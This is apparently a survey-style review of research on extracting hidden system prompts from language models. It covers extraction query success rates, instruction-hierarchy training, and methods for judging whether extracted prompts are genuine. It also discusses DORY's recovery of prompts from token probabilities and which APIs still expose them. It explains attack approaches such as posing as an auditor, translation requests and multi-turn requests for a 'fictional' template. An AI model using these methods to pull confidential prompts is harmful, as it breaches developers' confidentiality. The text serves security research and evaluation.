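Even the last figure is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. If each of 105 queries had an independent 0.7% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.993¹⁰⁵, or about 52%. Real queries are not independent, since a model that resists one will probably resist its paraphrases, so the true figure should be lower. Resistance also doesn't improve with every release. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, regressed on two tests,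 one of which checks whether a user can extract a secret from the system prompt.

The training behind these results addresses the willingness to comply. It teaches the model to apply OpenAI's ranking of instructions: system messages first, then the developer's, then the user's, then text from tools. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let B be the set of responses that all higher-ranking instructions allow, and C the set that satisfies the next instruction down. The model should then choose from

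B ∩ C if the two sets overlap, and from B otherwise.

If no higher-ranking instruction asks for secrecy, a user's request to repeat the prompt doesn't conflict with any of them, so a model that follows this rule should grant it. This may partly explain GPT-4.1's leaks in the tests by Das and colleagues, since a safety instruction in the prompt reduced the success rate of all three queries to 0%.

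This kind of training can also make a model refuse too much, since it can pass any extraction test by refusing whatever looks like a request for a secret, including requests it should grant. Guo and colleagues therefore added tasks where the system message says, for instance, that a password is not confidential, and counted a refusal as a failure. GPT-5-Mini's score on these tasks rose from 79% to 100% after training. Its resistance to human attackers, who adapted their attacks to its answers and tried to make it break many kinds of instructions, rose from 63.8% to 88.2%.

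## Telling a real prompt from an invented one

When an attack query produces what looks like a system prompt, the attacker usually has no original to compare it with. A model that can't or won't repeat its prompt may make up a convincing one. Zhang and colleagues point out that models write prompts about as well as people do, so good writing isn't evidence that a prompt is real.

The usual test is to compare the text extracted by several different queries. If it is the same each time, it probably comes from the context window. The weak point of this test is that it assumes a model would invent something different for each query.

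### Estimating how much of the prompt has leaked

Zhang and colleagues choose among extractions with a smaller model based on DeBERTa, a language model that reads text but doesn't generate it. To train it, they ran their attack queries on prompts they knew, so they could measure each extraction's accuracy, and made 16,000 training examples from the results. Each example joins all the extractions of one prompt in random order. The model learns to predict what share of the true prompt's tokens the first extraction contains by comparing it with the others.

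In an attack, each extraction eᵢ gets the score

P(eᵢ) = average over π of f(eᵢ | π(other extractions)),

where f is DeBERTa's prediction and π is an ordering of the other extractions. Zhang and colleagues average over eight random orderings. The extraction with the highest score becomes the guess, and its score doubles as a measure of confidence.

Among guesses that scored above 0.9, precision (the share that were correct) was above 90% on all three sets of prompts for five of the six models in the main comparison, and 80% for Alpaca-7B. Precision changed little at other thresholds. The estimator also worked on a kind of prompt it had not seen in training, the role descriptions, which made up one of the three sets.

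Some of this precision comes from the attack rather than the estimator. Llama-2-chat-70B leaked more than nine in ten prompts at least approximately, so an attacker who believed every guess would have been right about as often as one who used the estimator. Alpaca is a better test because only 53.6% of its guesses on the task descriptions were approximately right. The estimator's precision of 80% there means that it separated good guesses from bad ones.

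The estimator also predicts how much of the prompt is in the extraction, not how much of the extraction is real. GPT-4's list about anagrams counted as 100% leaked even though half of it came from the attack query. The correct score would also be 100% for an extraction that contained the whole prompt and ten invented rules. Since every service in the tests had a hidden prompt, the results don't show what the estimator would do with a model that had none.

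Long prompts cause a more basic problem, because all the extractions have to fit into DeBERTa's input. Zhang and colleagues list the learning rate, batch size and number of training steps, but not the maximum input length. DeBERTa models usually take about 512 tokens at a time, which is enough for a dozen extractions of a 40-token task description. A full set of 105 extractions of a 256-token prompt would be almost 27,000 tokens, so the software may have cut off most of the text even in the original tests. With a 7,000-token prompt, 512 tokens would cover only the opening of the first extraction, leaving nothing to compare it with.

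A newer model could take much longer inputs, but 105 extractions of that prompt would total 735,000 tokens, and the estimator would need retraining on long prompts. Comparing the extractions one section at a time looks more practical. In any case, the precision figures apply to short prompts.

### The agreement score

Zheng and colleagues, whose attack adapts its queries to each target, do without a trained estimator. They turn each extraction into a vector with an embedding model and measure two kinds of agreement. Self-consistency is the similarity of two extractions obtained by the same approach, such as claiming to be an auditor. Cross-consistency is the similarity of extractions obtained by different approaches, such as claiming to be an auditor and asking for a translation. The agreement score is the average:

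A = ½ [cos(e_s, e_s′) + cos(e_s, e_t)]

Here e_s and e_s′ come from two attempts with approach s, and e_t comes from approach t. DORY's uncertainty is a different quantity, computed from the token probabilities within an output. An attack succeeds if A is at least 0.7.

All 41 models passed, so the threshold rejected none of them. A threshold of 0.75 would have given a success rate of 90.2%, 0.80 would have given 73.2%, and 0.85 would have given 46.3%. Averaging self-consistency and cross-consistency also lets a model pass when its answers change with the approach. GLM-4.7 scored 0.931 for self-consistency and 0.650 for cross-consistency, and passed with an average of 0.791. Cross-consistency better tests whether the text depends on the question, and five models scored below 0.7 on it.

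The record of these scores is also inconsistent. According to the caption of the full results, the researchers recorded self-consistency for two models and cross-consistency for 32, but the table gives both for all 41. For MiniMax M2.1, the log shows a single extraction and a note that no further validation was needed, yet the table lists two scores that each require a comparison.

The main evidence for the agreement score is a correlation of 0.94 between agreement and similarity to the true prompt, which Zheng and colleagues measured as conversations progressed. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because both quantities will tend to rise as a model writes more about itself. They can therefore rise together within a conversation even if differences in score between models are a poor guide to differences in accuracy.

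A correlation also doesn't show that the two numbers are close. In controlled tests with known prompts and no defences, the similarity between extraction and prompt was 0.600 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.702 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.790 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Their agreement scores were 0.874, 0.850 and 0.909 in the main experiment, where the true prompts were unknown. The prompts differed between the two experiments, so the gap is only suggestive.

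The known prompts are a bigger concern. Zheng and colleagues built them from the identities and guidelines that the models had given in the earlier black-box experiment. A typical prompt contains the names of the model and its developer, an instruction to be helpful, safe and honest, and a list of things to refuse. A model that ignored this prompt and gave its standard description of itself would still match it fairly well. If the correlation comes from these prompts, as it appears to, it can't show whether a model was reading its prompt or reciting a self-description. A prompt with arbitrary rules that no model would guess would have been a much better test.

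### Checks against known prompts

A few extracted prompts can be compared with the original. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for its prompt in Spanish, French and Portuguese, translated the answers back into English, and compared them with a version that an Anthropic employee had posted. Most of the text matched, but all three extractions lacked the same three sentences, on widely held views, stereotyping and controversial topics, and had an extra sentence about not being able to open links or videos.

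Zhang and colleagues suggest that Anthropic had changed the prompt. The posted version was dated 4 March 2024 and the extractions gave the date as 13 March, so a change is plausible, especially as the missing sentences are next to each other in the original. But the posted prompt may have been for another model in the Claude 3 family, or the queried model may have left out the passage on contested topics whenever anyone asked for its prompt. The extracted text would be the same in every language under all three explanations, so the agreement between languages can't show which is right.

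Zheng and colleagues compared their extraction from Grok 4.1 Fast with the prompt xAI had published and found a similarity of 0.89. The extraction had the right markup tags and specific facts about a paid subscription, which a model would be unlikely to guess. For Claude Code, they compared their extractions with text that other researchers had recovered by decompiling the software. The extraction from the file-exploring subagent had a similarity of 0.94 to that text, and both contained the same ban on creating, changing or deleting files. These are good checks because the originals came from outside the attack. However, Grok was among those of the 41 models that revealed the most, and the file explorer has the shortest of the five Claude Code prompts.

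Gemini CLI and Codex CLI are open-source coding tools, so anyone can read their prompts in the source code. The similarity was 0.872 for Gemini CLI but only 0.671 for Codex CLI.

Zheng and colleagues also argue that the extractions have the structure one would expect of real prompts. They report that 91% contain explicit priority statements, in line with published work on how models rank instructions, but their table marks a priority hierarchy for only 12 of the 41 models. Even if the 91% figure were correct, it would be weak evidence, because a model can learn from published work what a system prompt should look like.

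### When inventions agree

Suppose that a pair of extractions is equally likely to be real or invented, and that two real ones agree 90% of the time. If two inventions agree only 5% of the time, then agreement raises the probability that the pair is real to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05) ≈ 95%.

But a model may have a stock description of itself that it gives whenever someone asks about its instructions. If inventions then agree 80% of the time, the probability is

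0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 53%,

and the attacker has learned almost nothing. More attempts don't help much if they all draw on the same stock description.

Some models describe themselves falsely. Of the 41 models that passed Zheng and colleagues' agreement test, 11 (26.8%) named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. Six never gave the right name under any approach, and three corrected themselves when the attacker confronted them with information about the service they were running on. The wrong names probably didn't come from system prompts, since a company is unlikely to put a competitor's name in its prompt. Zheng and colleagues attribute the errors to training on text from other companies' models, which seems right.

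Outputs can also pass on this score when they openly contradict each other. The outputs from StepFun's model Step3 named StepFun when the query claimed authority, DeepSeek under three other approaches, and OpenAI under role-play. They still passed with a score of 0.770, presumably because a company's name is a tiny part of a long self-description.

Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, wrote the system prompts themselves and still found models claiming false identities. They asked 16 models to identify themselves, their developer and the developer's country, hiding the questions in stories, puzzles or images. The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 0% to 82%. The questions were meant to trip the models up, so plain questions would probably produce fewer errors.

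Newer versions did much better, with the rate falling from 61% to 11% between two versions of Kimi and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen. But their extractions aren't much easier to trust, because a model trained to state its name correctly can do so even without a system prompt.

A model's mistakes about its identity can go beyond its name. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) includes categories for models that misstate their purpose, version or capabilities, or that link to another company's service. Real system prompts contain the same kind of product information.

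Repeated errors are common outside self-description too. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and science questions and picked out the wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. They scored several methods on telling wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method based on agreement scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied from sample to sample, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated ones. That failure follows almost by definition, since a repeated error shows the same agreement as a consistent right answer. The less obvious finding is that larger models made fewer varying errors than smaller ones but about as many repeated ones.

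Tan and colleagues found that using a second model partly helps. Llama-3.1-70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's repeated errors, and adding evidence from another model's internal states made repeated errors easier to detect. This may work less well for hidden prompts, because the second model doesn't have the prompt and false self-descriptions spread between models. Four of the 41 models in Zheng and colleagues' study falsely claimed to come from Anthropic.

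### What the extractions contained

The amount of detail in an extraction therefore matters more than how often it recurs. Of the prompts Zheng and colleagues extracted, only Grok's reached the verbatim tier. Extractions in the strong semantic tier paraphrase the prompt but include specific rules and their order of priority. About two-thirds fell into the weak semantic tier and included little more than an identity and generic guidelines.

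Agreement between extractions is least informative for the weak tier. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the score with two extractions, of 847 and 923 tokens. Both describe an assistant that "Company Y" created, that tries to be helpful and honest, and that refuses harmful requests. They call the similarity of 0.891 "successful extraction with high confidence", but nearly any commercial assistant would give a similar description of itself.

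Zheng and colleagues think weak extractions are so common because models learn to describe their behaviour rather than quote their instructions. Another possibility is that many of the models had no hidden prompt. The researchers reached them through an API, where the developer building a product normally supplies the prompt. Anthropic notes that the system prompt updates for its consumer apps do not apply to its API. Of the 41 models, 23 had public weights, and the Future of Life Institute points out that the user or the hosting service decides on the prompt for such models. If a model had no prompt, even a stable extraction could only be a self-description.

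One attack practically asked the model to invent a prompt. GPT-5.2-codex produced its supposed prompt at the end of an 11-turn conversation in which the attacker asked for a complete template that the model could present as fictional. Zheng and colleagues write that the template mirrors the structure of the actual prompt, but they had no original to compare it with.

An attacker who can run the same model without the product's prompt can send it the same queries as a control and discount whatever it writes in both cases. A rule about being honest, for example, would probably appear in both cases. If two extractions from the product both make an exception for songs published before 1929, and the model without the prompt never mentions such a date, the exception is much more likely to be real. This control would wrongly discount real instructions that repeat what the model learned in training.

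### Choosing one extraction or merging several

Even when the extractions are mostly real, they may be missing different parts of the prompt. Suppose a library's chatbot has a four-sentence prompt, and three attack queries produce extractions A, B and C.

| Sentence | In the prompt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You are the help desk of a town library. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answer in at most three sentences. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
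| Renew a loan only if nobody has reserved the book. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Send questions about fines to the front desk. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Be helpful, honest and respectful. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recommend books that suit the member's age. | No | No | No | Yes |

Each extraction is missing part of the prompt. A bot copied from B, for example, would renew books that other members were waiting for. Merging all three extractions recovers all four real sentences, but it also includes both inventions. If the attacker keeps only what appears in at least two extractions, all four real sentences remain and the invented advice on children's books is removed. But the invented stock line about being helpful also remains, because it appears in all three.

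Zhang and colleagues found that choosing one of several extractions was good enough, though they note that an attacker could combine them in a more sophisticated way. Choosing one is reasonable for prompts of a few sentences.

With long prompts, the choice matters more. If each extraction randomly misses 20% of a 200-sentence prompt, any one of them lacks about 40 sentences. Merging three leaves only 0.2³ = 0.8% missing, or one or two sentences. Requiring each sentence to appear at least twice leaves

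3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

missing, or about 21 sentences. So the filter that keeps out one-off inventions also discards some of the real prompt. And if a model omits the same passage every time, merging can't restore it.

Work on long factual answers provides direct evidence for merging. In *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024) drew 50 answers to each question, split them into sentences and grouped sentences with similar meanings. They dropped the groups that were too small and had the model combine the rest into one answer. On a set of ambiguous questions, ChatGPT's merged answers contained 44.1% of the reference facts, compared with 39.1% for the most consistent single answer and 37.1% for an ordinary one. The merged answers were also more than 50% longer than the most consistent single answers. An attacker who wanted the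 prompt's exact wording would have to skip the last step, in which the model rewrites the text.

Li and colleagues build a merged prompt in stages. Their attack first recovers an outline, then works through it part by part, adding what it finds to the text so far and using that text to write further queries. This lets the attack query each section of a long prompt separately, but the extractions are no longer independent, since invented text in the outline can affect every later one.

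They have a rule for catching inventions. After each round i, the attack calculates the share of new tokens,

Gᵢ = |Tᵢ \ Tᵢ₋₁| / |Tᵢ₋₁|,

where Tᵢ is the set of distinct tokens in the reconstruction and Tᵢ \ Tᵢ₋₁ contains those that were not there a round earlier. It also compares its successive notes on what is still missing. If the notes stay much the same while many new tokens keep arriving, the attack treats this as a sign of invention and restarts with a different line of questioning. If the notes stay the same and few new tokens arrive, it concludes that it has found everything and stops.

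A model that repeats the same false text adds no new tokens, so the invented text would count as finished under this rule. The invented duties in the reconstructed prompt for the stock-control bot passed the rule.

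## Recovering a prompt from output text and token probabilities

Someone who sees only one answer to another person's prompt has no extractions to compare. The main clues are the words the answer reuses from the prompt. A model asked to suggest topics for a presentation about mental health will probably mention topics, a presentation and mental health in its first sentence. But dozens or hundreds of other words follow, and the text alone doesn't show which words came from the prompt.

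DORY, which a group at Zhejiang University published in May 2024, uses token probabilities to find words from the hidden prompt. Its premise is that a model assigns a higher probability to a word that is already in the prompt. The method needs no training and no attack queries, but the attacker must have the probability of every token in the answer and be able to send the same model a few requests.

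### Uncertainty and length

Take a hidden prompt x and an answer s with tokens s₁, …, s_N. The uncertainty of one token is

PE(sᵢ, x) = −log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, x).

This is 0 for a token the model was certain of, and it grows as the probability falls. PE stands for predictive entropy. For the whole answer, *DORY* adds up the uncertainties and then divides by the number of tokens:

PE(s, x) = Σᵢ −log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, x)

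LN-PE(s, x) = PE(s, x) / N

LN-PE is the length-normalised version of PE. The attacker can use these formulas without knowing x, because the service computes the probabilities with the prompt in place and returns them with the text.

The researchers first checked whether an answer's uncertainty predicts how well a model can recover the prompt that produced it. If it does, uncertainty and recovery quality should have a strong negative correlation, since confident answers should reveal more about the prompt.

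| Model | Correlation with PE | Correlation with LN-PE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.058 | −0.757 |
| Llama-2-7B Chat | −0.889 | −0.742 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 0.474 | −0.827 |

Every extra token adds to PE, so a long answer can score as more uncertain than a short one even when the model was surer of it. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a PE of 21.1, while an answer of 10 tokens, each with probability 0.2, has a PE of only 16.1. LN-PE divides by length, which gives 0.11 and 1.61 and puts the two in the right order. PE did better than LN-PE on Llama 2, so length must have been informative there, but on ChatGLM2 PE ranked answers in the wrong order. Of the two, only LN-PE behaves the same on all three models.

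However, a correlation between whole answers is of limited use to an attacker. Some prompts are harder to recover than others. A request for a poem allows many answers, so the model is unsure which words to use, and few of the words it chooses come from the request. An attacker who knows this has reason to distrust the guess but still can't improve it.

Comparing individual tokens is more useful. Tokens that also appeared in the prompt had 40.0% to 60.7% lower uncertainty than the rest, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Ye and colleagues later found a related pattern using an encoder trained to turn answers into a representation that a model could decode as a prompt. The encoder raised the attention on words shared with the prompt from 1.46 to 1.70 times the average for the answer, without labels identifying those words.

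Low uncertainty has other causes. Grammar makes some words predictable, and so does repetition within the answer. One of DORY's example answers is a toothpaste jingle in which the chorus appears three times. By the third time, the model can copy the whole chorus from its own text, so its uncertainty will be close to zero for every word, even though the prompt contained none of those lines.

### How DORY works

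DORY makes a first guess at the prompt, looks for evidence in the token probabilities, and guesses again.

1. The attacker shows the model a few answers with the prompts that produced them, adds the target answer, and has the model guess its prompt. This guess is the draft.
2. The model picks out a key sentence, the one that best reflects the meaning of the whole answer. Again it has a few examples to follow.
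3. The attacker keeps the tokens of the key sentence whose uncertainty is below α = LN-PE(s, x), the average for the whole answer. These are the hints.
4. The attacker sends the draft to the same model as a prompt, and collects a new answer with its probabilities.
5. The attacker takes the tokens of the new answer whose uncertainty is below β, the average for the new answer, and removes any that are already hints. What remains is the noise: noise = draft hints \ hints.
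6. The model receives the original answer, the draft, the hints and the noise, along with five worked examples, and writes the final guess.

Using only the key sentence reduces the number of false hints, which are words that are predictable for reasons other than appearing in the prompt. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of the tokens shared with the prompt fall below the uncertainty threshold, and 60% of the others do too. An answer with 10 shared tokens and 140 others would give 9 real hints and 84 false ones. A key sentence with 8 shared tokens and 7 others would give about 7 real hints and 4 false ones. A difference in average uncertainty therefore isn't enough to pick out the prompt's words from a whole answer.

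The attacker cannot compare the draft with the hidden prompt, so in steps 4 and 5 DORY compares the answer generated from the draft with the original answer. If the draft contains a wrong word, the model will tend to repeat it with high confidence in the new answer, although it was not among the words the model generated with high confidence in the original.

The worked examples in *DORY* show the intended effect. In one, the draft asks for a Python function to find the "biggest" number in a list. The hints are "function", "largest" and "number", the noise is "biggest", and the corrected prompt asks for the "largest" number. In another, the original answer describes a guessing game called Number Quest. The draft includes this name, and the method marks "Quest" as noise even though the word is in the original answer. The model had probably invented the name, so its uncertainty about it was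 higher in the original answer than when the draft supplied it.

The rule for noise can also catch words that belong in the prompt. In the jingle example, the only hint is "brand" and the only noise is "commercial". The draft mentions toothpaste, so the new answer would almost certainly include that word with high probability. Since "toothpaste" is not among the hints, the formula should class it as noise, even though the corrected prompt contains it. The hints in the examples also include hardly any words like "the" and "of", which would often pass the threshold. The researchers seem to have tidied the examples by hand or applied a filter that the formulas leave out.

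### A worked example

Suppose the hidden prompt is "Suggest a name for my bakery" and the model answers "Name your bakery Golden Crust." Each word counts as one token, as does the full stop, and the whole answer is the key sentence. The uncertainties below use natural logarithms.

| Token | Probability | Uncertainty | Hint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.90 | 0.105 | Yes |
| your | 0.50 | 0.693 | No |
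| bakery | 0.80 | 0.223 | Yes |
| Golden | 0.20 | 1.609 | No |
| Crust | 0.95 | 0.051 | Yes |
| . | 0.60 | 0.511 | Yes |

The uncertainties add up to 3.193, so LN-PE = 3.193 / 6 = 0.532. Tokens 1, 3, 5 and 6 are below this threshold. Two of them, "Name" and "bakery", are real clues. The full stop is useless, and "Crust" is misleading because its uncertainty was low only after the model had written "Golden".

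An uncertainty of 0.532 corresponds to a probability of e^(−0.532) = 0.587, which is the geometric mean of the six probabilities, so the threshold keeps the tokens that were more probable than this average. A few very surprising tokens can raise the threshold a lot. "Golden" accounts for half of the total uncertainty here, and without it the threshold would drop to 0.317 and exclude the full stop. Most answers have a few such tokens, so the threshold will usually keep more than half of the rest.

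Small changes in probability can also affect whether a token near the threshold counts as a hint. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1's token probabilities fluctuated when it was sent the same one-letter prompt over two weeks, because they depend slightly on the hardware and on the other requests the service is handling. If the full stop's probability fell from 0.60 to 0.58, its uncertainty would rise to 0.545, above the new threshold of 0.538, and it would no longer be a hint.

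### What the tests found

The DORY experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-2-7B Chat and ChatGLM2-6B, with 10,000 prompts from each of three collections. Alpaca and Self-Instruct contain general instructions, and Arxiv Math contains mathematical questions. Each model produced the answers by always outputting its most probable token, then recovered the prompts by sampling with more randomness. The scores are averages over three attempts.

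Each prompt was an instruction with nothing else in the context window. *DORY* lists recovering system prompts as a use for the method, but its experiments don't include a system prompt followed by a user's message.

The prompts were also very short. An appendix counts prompts of more than 20 tokens as "relatively longer", and these made up about 39% of the Alpaca prompts, 70% of the Self-Instruct prompts and 3% of the mathematical questions. Junbo Zhao of Zhejiang University co-wrote both this paper and the one by Ye and colleagues, so the criticism that DORY does poorly on long, complex prompts comes partly from one of its developers.

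The main baseline is few-shot guessing, which uses five examples and stops at the draft. Other baselines are a trained inversion model and jailbreak requests. The table gives BLEU-1, which counts single shared words and penalizes short guesses in the same way as ordinary BLEU.

| Model | Prompts | Few-shot | Trained model | DORY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Alpaca | 28.41 | – | 43.24 |
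| GPT-3.5-turbo | Self-Instruct | 25.80 | – | 34.71 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Arxiv Math | 23.89 | – | 49.23 |
| Llama-2-7B Chat | Alpaca | 30.92 | 18.32 | 42.75 |
| Llama-2-7B Chat | Self-Instruct | 24.89 | 17.99 | 27.50 |
| Llama-2-7B Chat | Arxiv Math | 25.74 | 31.54 | 32.86 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | Alpaca | 18.34 | 19.71 | 29.08 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | Self-Instruct | 12.49 | 22.14 | 25.21 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | Arxiv Math | 55.09 | 35.00 | 58.41 |

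DORY has the best score in every row. The paper's headline improvement of "10.82%" is DORY's average lead over few-shot guessing, in BLEU-1 points. The lead ranges from 2.6 to 25.3 points.

The lead is much smaller on the other measures, averaging 2.2 points on ROUGE-L, 1.4 on METEOR and 1.7 on semantic similarity over the same nine rows. For GPT-3.5 on Alpaca, ROUGE-L and semantic similarity both fell slightly even though BLEU-1 rose by almost 15 points.

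Length may explain much of this. For a 20-token prompt, a 10-token guess with 7 tokens right and in order scores 26 on BLEU-1, which penalizes short guesses, and 47 on ROUGE-L. A 20-token guess with 9 tokens right and in order scores 45 on both. The longer guess has only two more correct tokens, but its BLEU-1 score is 19 points higher and its ROUGE-L score is 2 points lower. If the hints mainly made the guesses longer, the scores would look much like those of GPT-3.5 on Alpaca. Comparing the average length of the guesses would show whether this happened.

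### Do the probabilities matter?

The researchers also ran parts of the method separately on GPT-3.5. The last row below comes from another test, in which they replaced the threshold α with fixed values from 0.05 to 0.5.

| Version | Alpaca BLEU-1 | Alpaca METEOR | Alpaca ROUGE-L | Math BLEU-1 | Math METEOR | Math ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 28.41 | 22.04 | 48.11 | 23.89 | 28.89 | 53.46 |
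| Hints | 40.88 | 22.63 | 48.50 | 45.20 | 35.24 | 59.82 |
| Hints and noise | 43.24 | 22.19 | 47.67 | 49.23 | 35.26 | 59.97 |
| Hints and noise, fixed α | 40.4–40.7 | 20.4–20.5 | 41.7–41.9 | 46.3–47.4 | 32.6–33.1 | 54.0–54.8 |

Hints account for 84% of the BLEU-1 gain on both sets of prompts. The noise step adds 2.4 points on Alpaca and 4.0 on the mathematical questions. However, it barely changes METEOR and ROUGE-L on the mathematical questions and slightly lowers them on Alpaca, possibly because the noise sometimes includes words like "toothpaste" that should stay in the prompt.

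This ablation tests the value of the hints but doesn't isolate the value of the probabilities. A model that receives keywords from the most informative sentence of an answer, plus a second chance to guess, might do better regardless of how the keywords were chosen. The obvious control would use every content word in that sentence and ignore the probabilities.

The fixed thresholds come closest to such a control, but their results are puzzling. At α = 0.05, only tokens with a probability above 95% become hints, while at α = 0.5, any token above 61% does. These thresholds should select quite different words, yet their Alpaca scores differ by less than 0.3 BLEU-1 points, which suggests that the choice of words matters little. But the LN-PE threshold beats the best fixed one by 2.5 points on BLEU-1 and almost 6 on ROUGE-L. For a confident model like GPT-3.5, LN-PE probably falls within the tested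 range for many answers, so it is hard to see why adapting the threshold would help so much when changing it tenfold made little difference. On Alpaca, the fixed thresholds even scored worse on ROUGE-L than using no hints. Perhaps something else also differed between the runs.

Replacing the second threshold, β, with a fixed value reduced BLEU-1 by less, 0.3 to 1.1 points on Alpaca and 1.1 to 1.7 points on the mathematical questions.

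The evidence is good that prompt words have lower uncertainty and that DORY beats a single few-shot guess on short prompts. The evidence that uncertainty explains this advantage is weaker.

### The comparison with a trained model

*Language Model Inversion* (2023) describes the competing method, which trains a separate model on examples to recover a prompt from the next-token probabilities it produced. The input is the full list of probabilities for the token after the prompt, with one number for each token in the vocabulary, or 32,000 for Llama 2. GPT-3.5 is missing from the comparison, presumably because OpenAI's interface never returned anything like the full list.

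*DORY* reports a lead of 8.05 BLEU-1 points over this model, but the six differences in its table average 11.85. Neither figure is very informative, because the researchers retrained the model on 5,000 examples, while the original version was trained on 2 million. Retraining was reasonable because their datasets were much smaller, but those datasets could have provided many more than 5,000 examples.

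With more training data, the trained inversion model caught up with DORY. For Llama 2, it needed at least 40,000 examples on Alpaca and Self-Instruct, and about 5,000 on the mathematical questions. For ChatGLM2, it needed at least 40,000 on Alpaca and Arxiv Math, and 10,000 on Self-Instruct. Even 40,000 examples is only 2% of the original training set. So DORY is the better choice for an attacker with few examples, but a fully trained inversion model would probably have beaten it on the same prompts.

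DORY can outperform the trained model without the full probability distribution, which the paper presents as remarkable. But DORY uses the entire answer, which often contains words from the prompt, while the trained model uses only the probabilities at one position.

Results from Ye and colleagues suggest that text is the better source when training data are limited. They trained two inversion models on 15,000 prompts from each of eight collections, with Llama-2-7B Chat as the target. The model using next-token probabilities averaged 21.47 on BLEU, while output2prompt, which uses output text, averaged 35.34. With four examples and no further training, GPT-4o scored 26.75 and GPT-3.5 scored 15.51. DORY's first draft is also a few-shot guess, so DORY might well improve with a better model. The DORY experiments left out GPT-4 because of its cost.

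Later work combines output text with token probabilities. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025) trained an inversion model on the full probabilities at several successive positions in the answer. This would normally be far too much data to use, but a language model computes its tens of thousands of probabilities from a much shorter internal vector (4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B), so a linear map can compress them without losing information. Nazir and colleagues also tested their method on hidden system messages, and conclude that next-token probabilities leak considerably more information than people had realised.

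### Who can still see token probabilities

DORY needs only the probability of each token the model produced, which is the least probability information an interface can expose. It was reasonable to expect this from a commercial model in 2024, but it is much less reasonable now.

Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, surveyed which token probabilities the closed models return. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 give probabilities for up to 20 candidates at each position. GPT-5 gives none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 give up to 5, depending on the settings. Google added token probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, when Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, promoted them as a way to see why the model chose one word over another. Gemini 3.0 Pro dropped them that November. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*,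 asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug and was told that it was intended for all the 3.X models. Claude has never returned token probabilities. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the service ignores requests for them from software written for OpenAI's interface.

GPT-6 models can return token probabilities only when reasoning, the hidden work a model does before it answers, is switched off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for these probabilities if reasoning is on. Developers can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so these two models can't return token probabilities.

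| Model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes, up to 20 candidates |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | With some settings, up to 5 candidates |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently, with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes, up to 20 candidates |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro and later | No |
| Claude, all models | No |

The documentation isn't always reliable. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a paper on watermarking, lists Gemini among the services with a documented limit of 20, months after the newest Gemini models had stopped returning any. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers reported getting the chosen token's probability from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, but 5.2 and 5.4 often failed when asked for two or more candidates. That failure wouldn't affect DORY, but it would matter much more to an attack that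 needs the whole distribution.

Open-weight models are the main exception to this trend. Anyone who runs one can read every token probability, and some hosting services return them too. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities. These endpoints included versions of Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral, as well as all the available models from xAI. *Echoes within the Reasoning* also lists DeepSeek's own interface as a source of token probabilities, but notes that some of DeepSeek's reasoning models may not return them.

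An interface that returns token probabilities sends them to whoever made the request. For a product, that is normally the developer, who already knows the prompt. The product's users, and people who come across its answers online, generally see only text. If the model is open-weight, an attacker can run it themselves, but they would need the hidden prompt to reproduce the original probabilities. In a distributed system, whoever hosts the model's last layers has access to the probabilities because they compute them for each token. A user who can query the product many times may also be able to recover the prompt, since *Language Model Inversion* found that repeated sampling can reveal enough of the distribution to reconstruct a prompt, even if the service returns only text.

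DORY might work less well on models that reason before answering, even where the probabilities are available. A model that has already worked out its wording in hidden reasoning will assign high probability to nearly every word in the final answer, whether or not the word came from the prompt. The three models in the 2024 tests all answered directly, so the gap of 40% to 60% between prompt words and other words may not hold for a model that reasons first.

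## The assumption that the prompt is in the input window

Direct querying works only if the model's input contains both the attack query and the hidden prompt, with the prompt present as text that the model can copy. This requirement is presumably the "special assumption" that Ye and colleagues object to. It holds for nearly every ordinary chatbot but fails in several other settings, one of which explains why two papers found that asking for the prompt hardly works.

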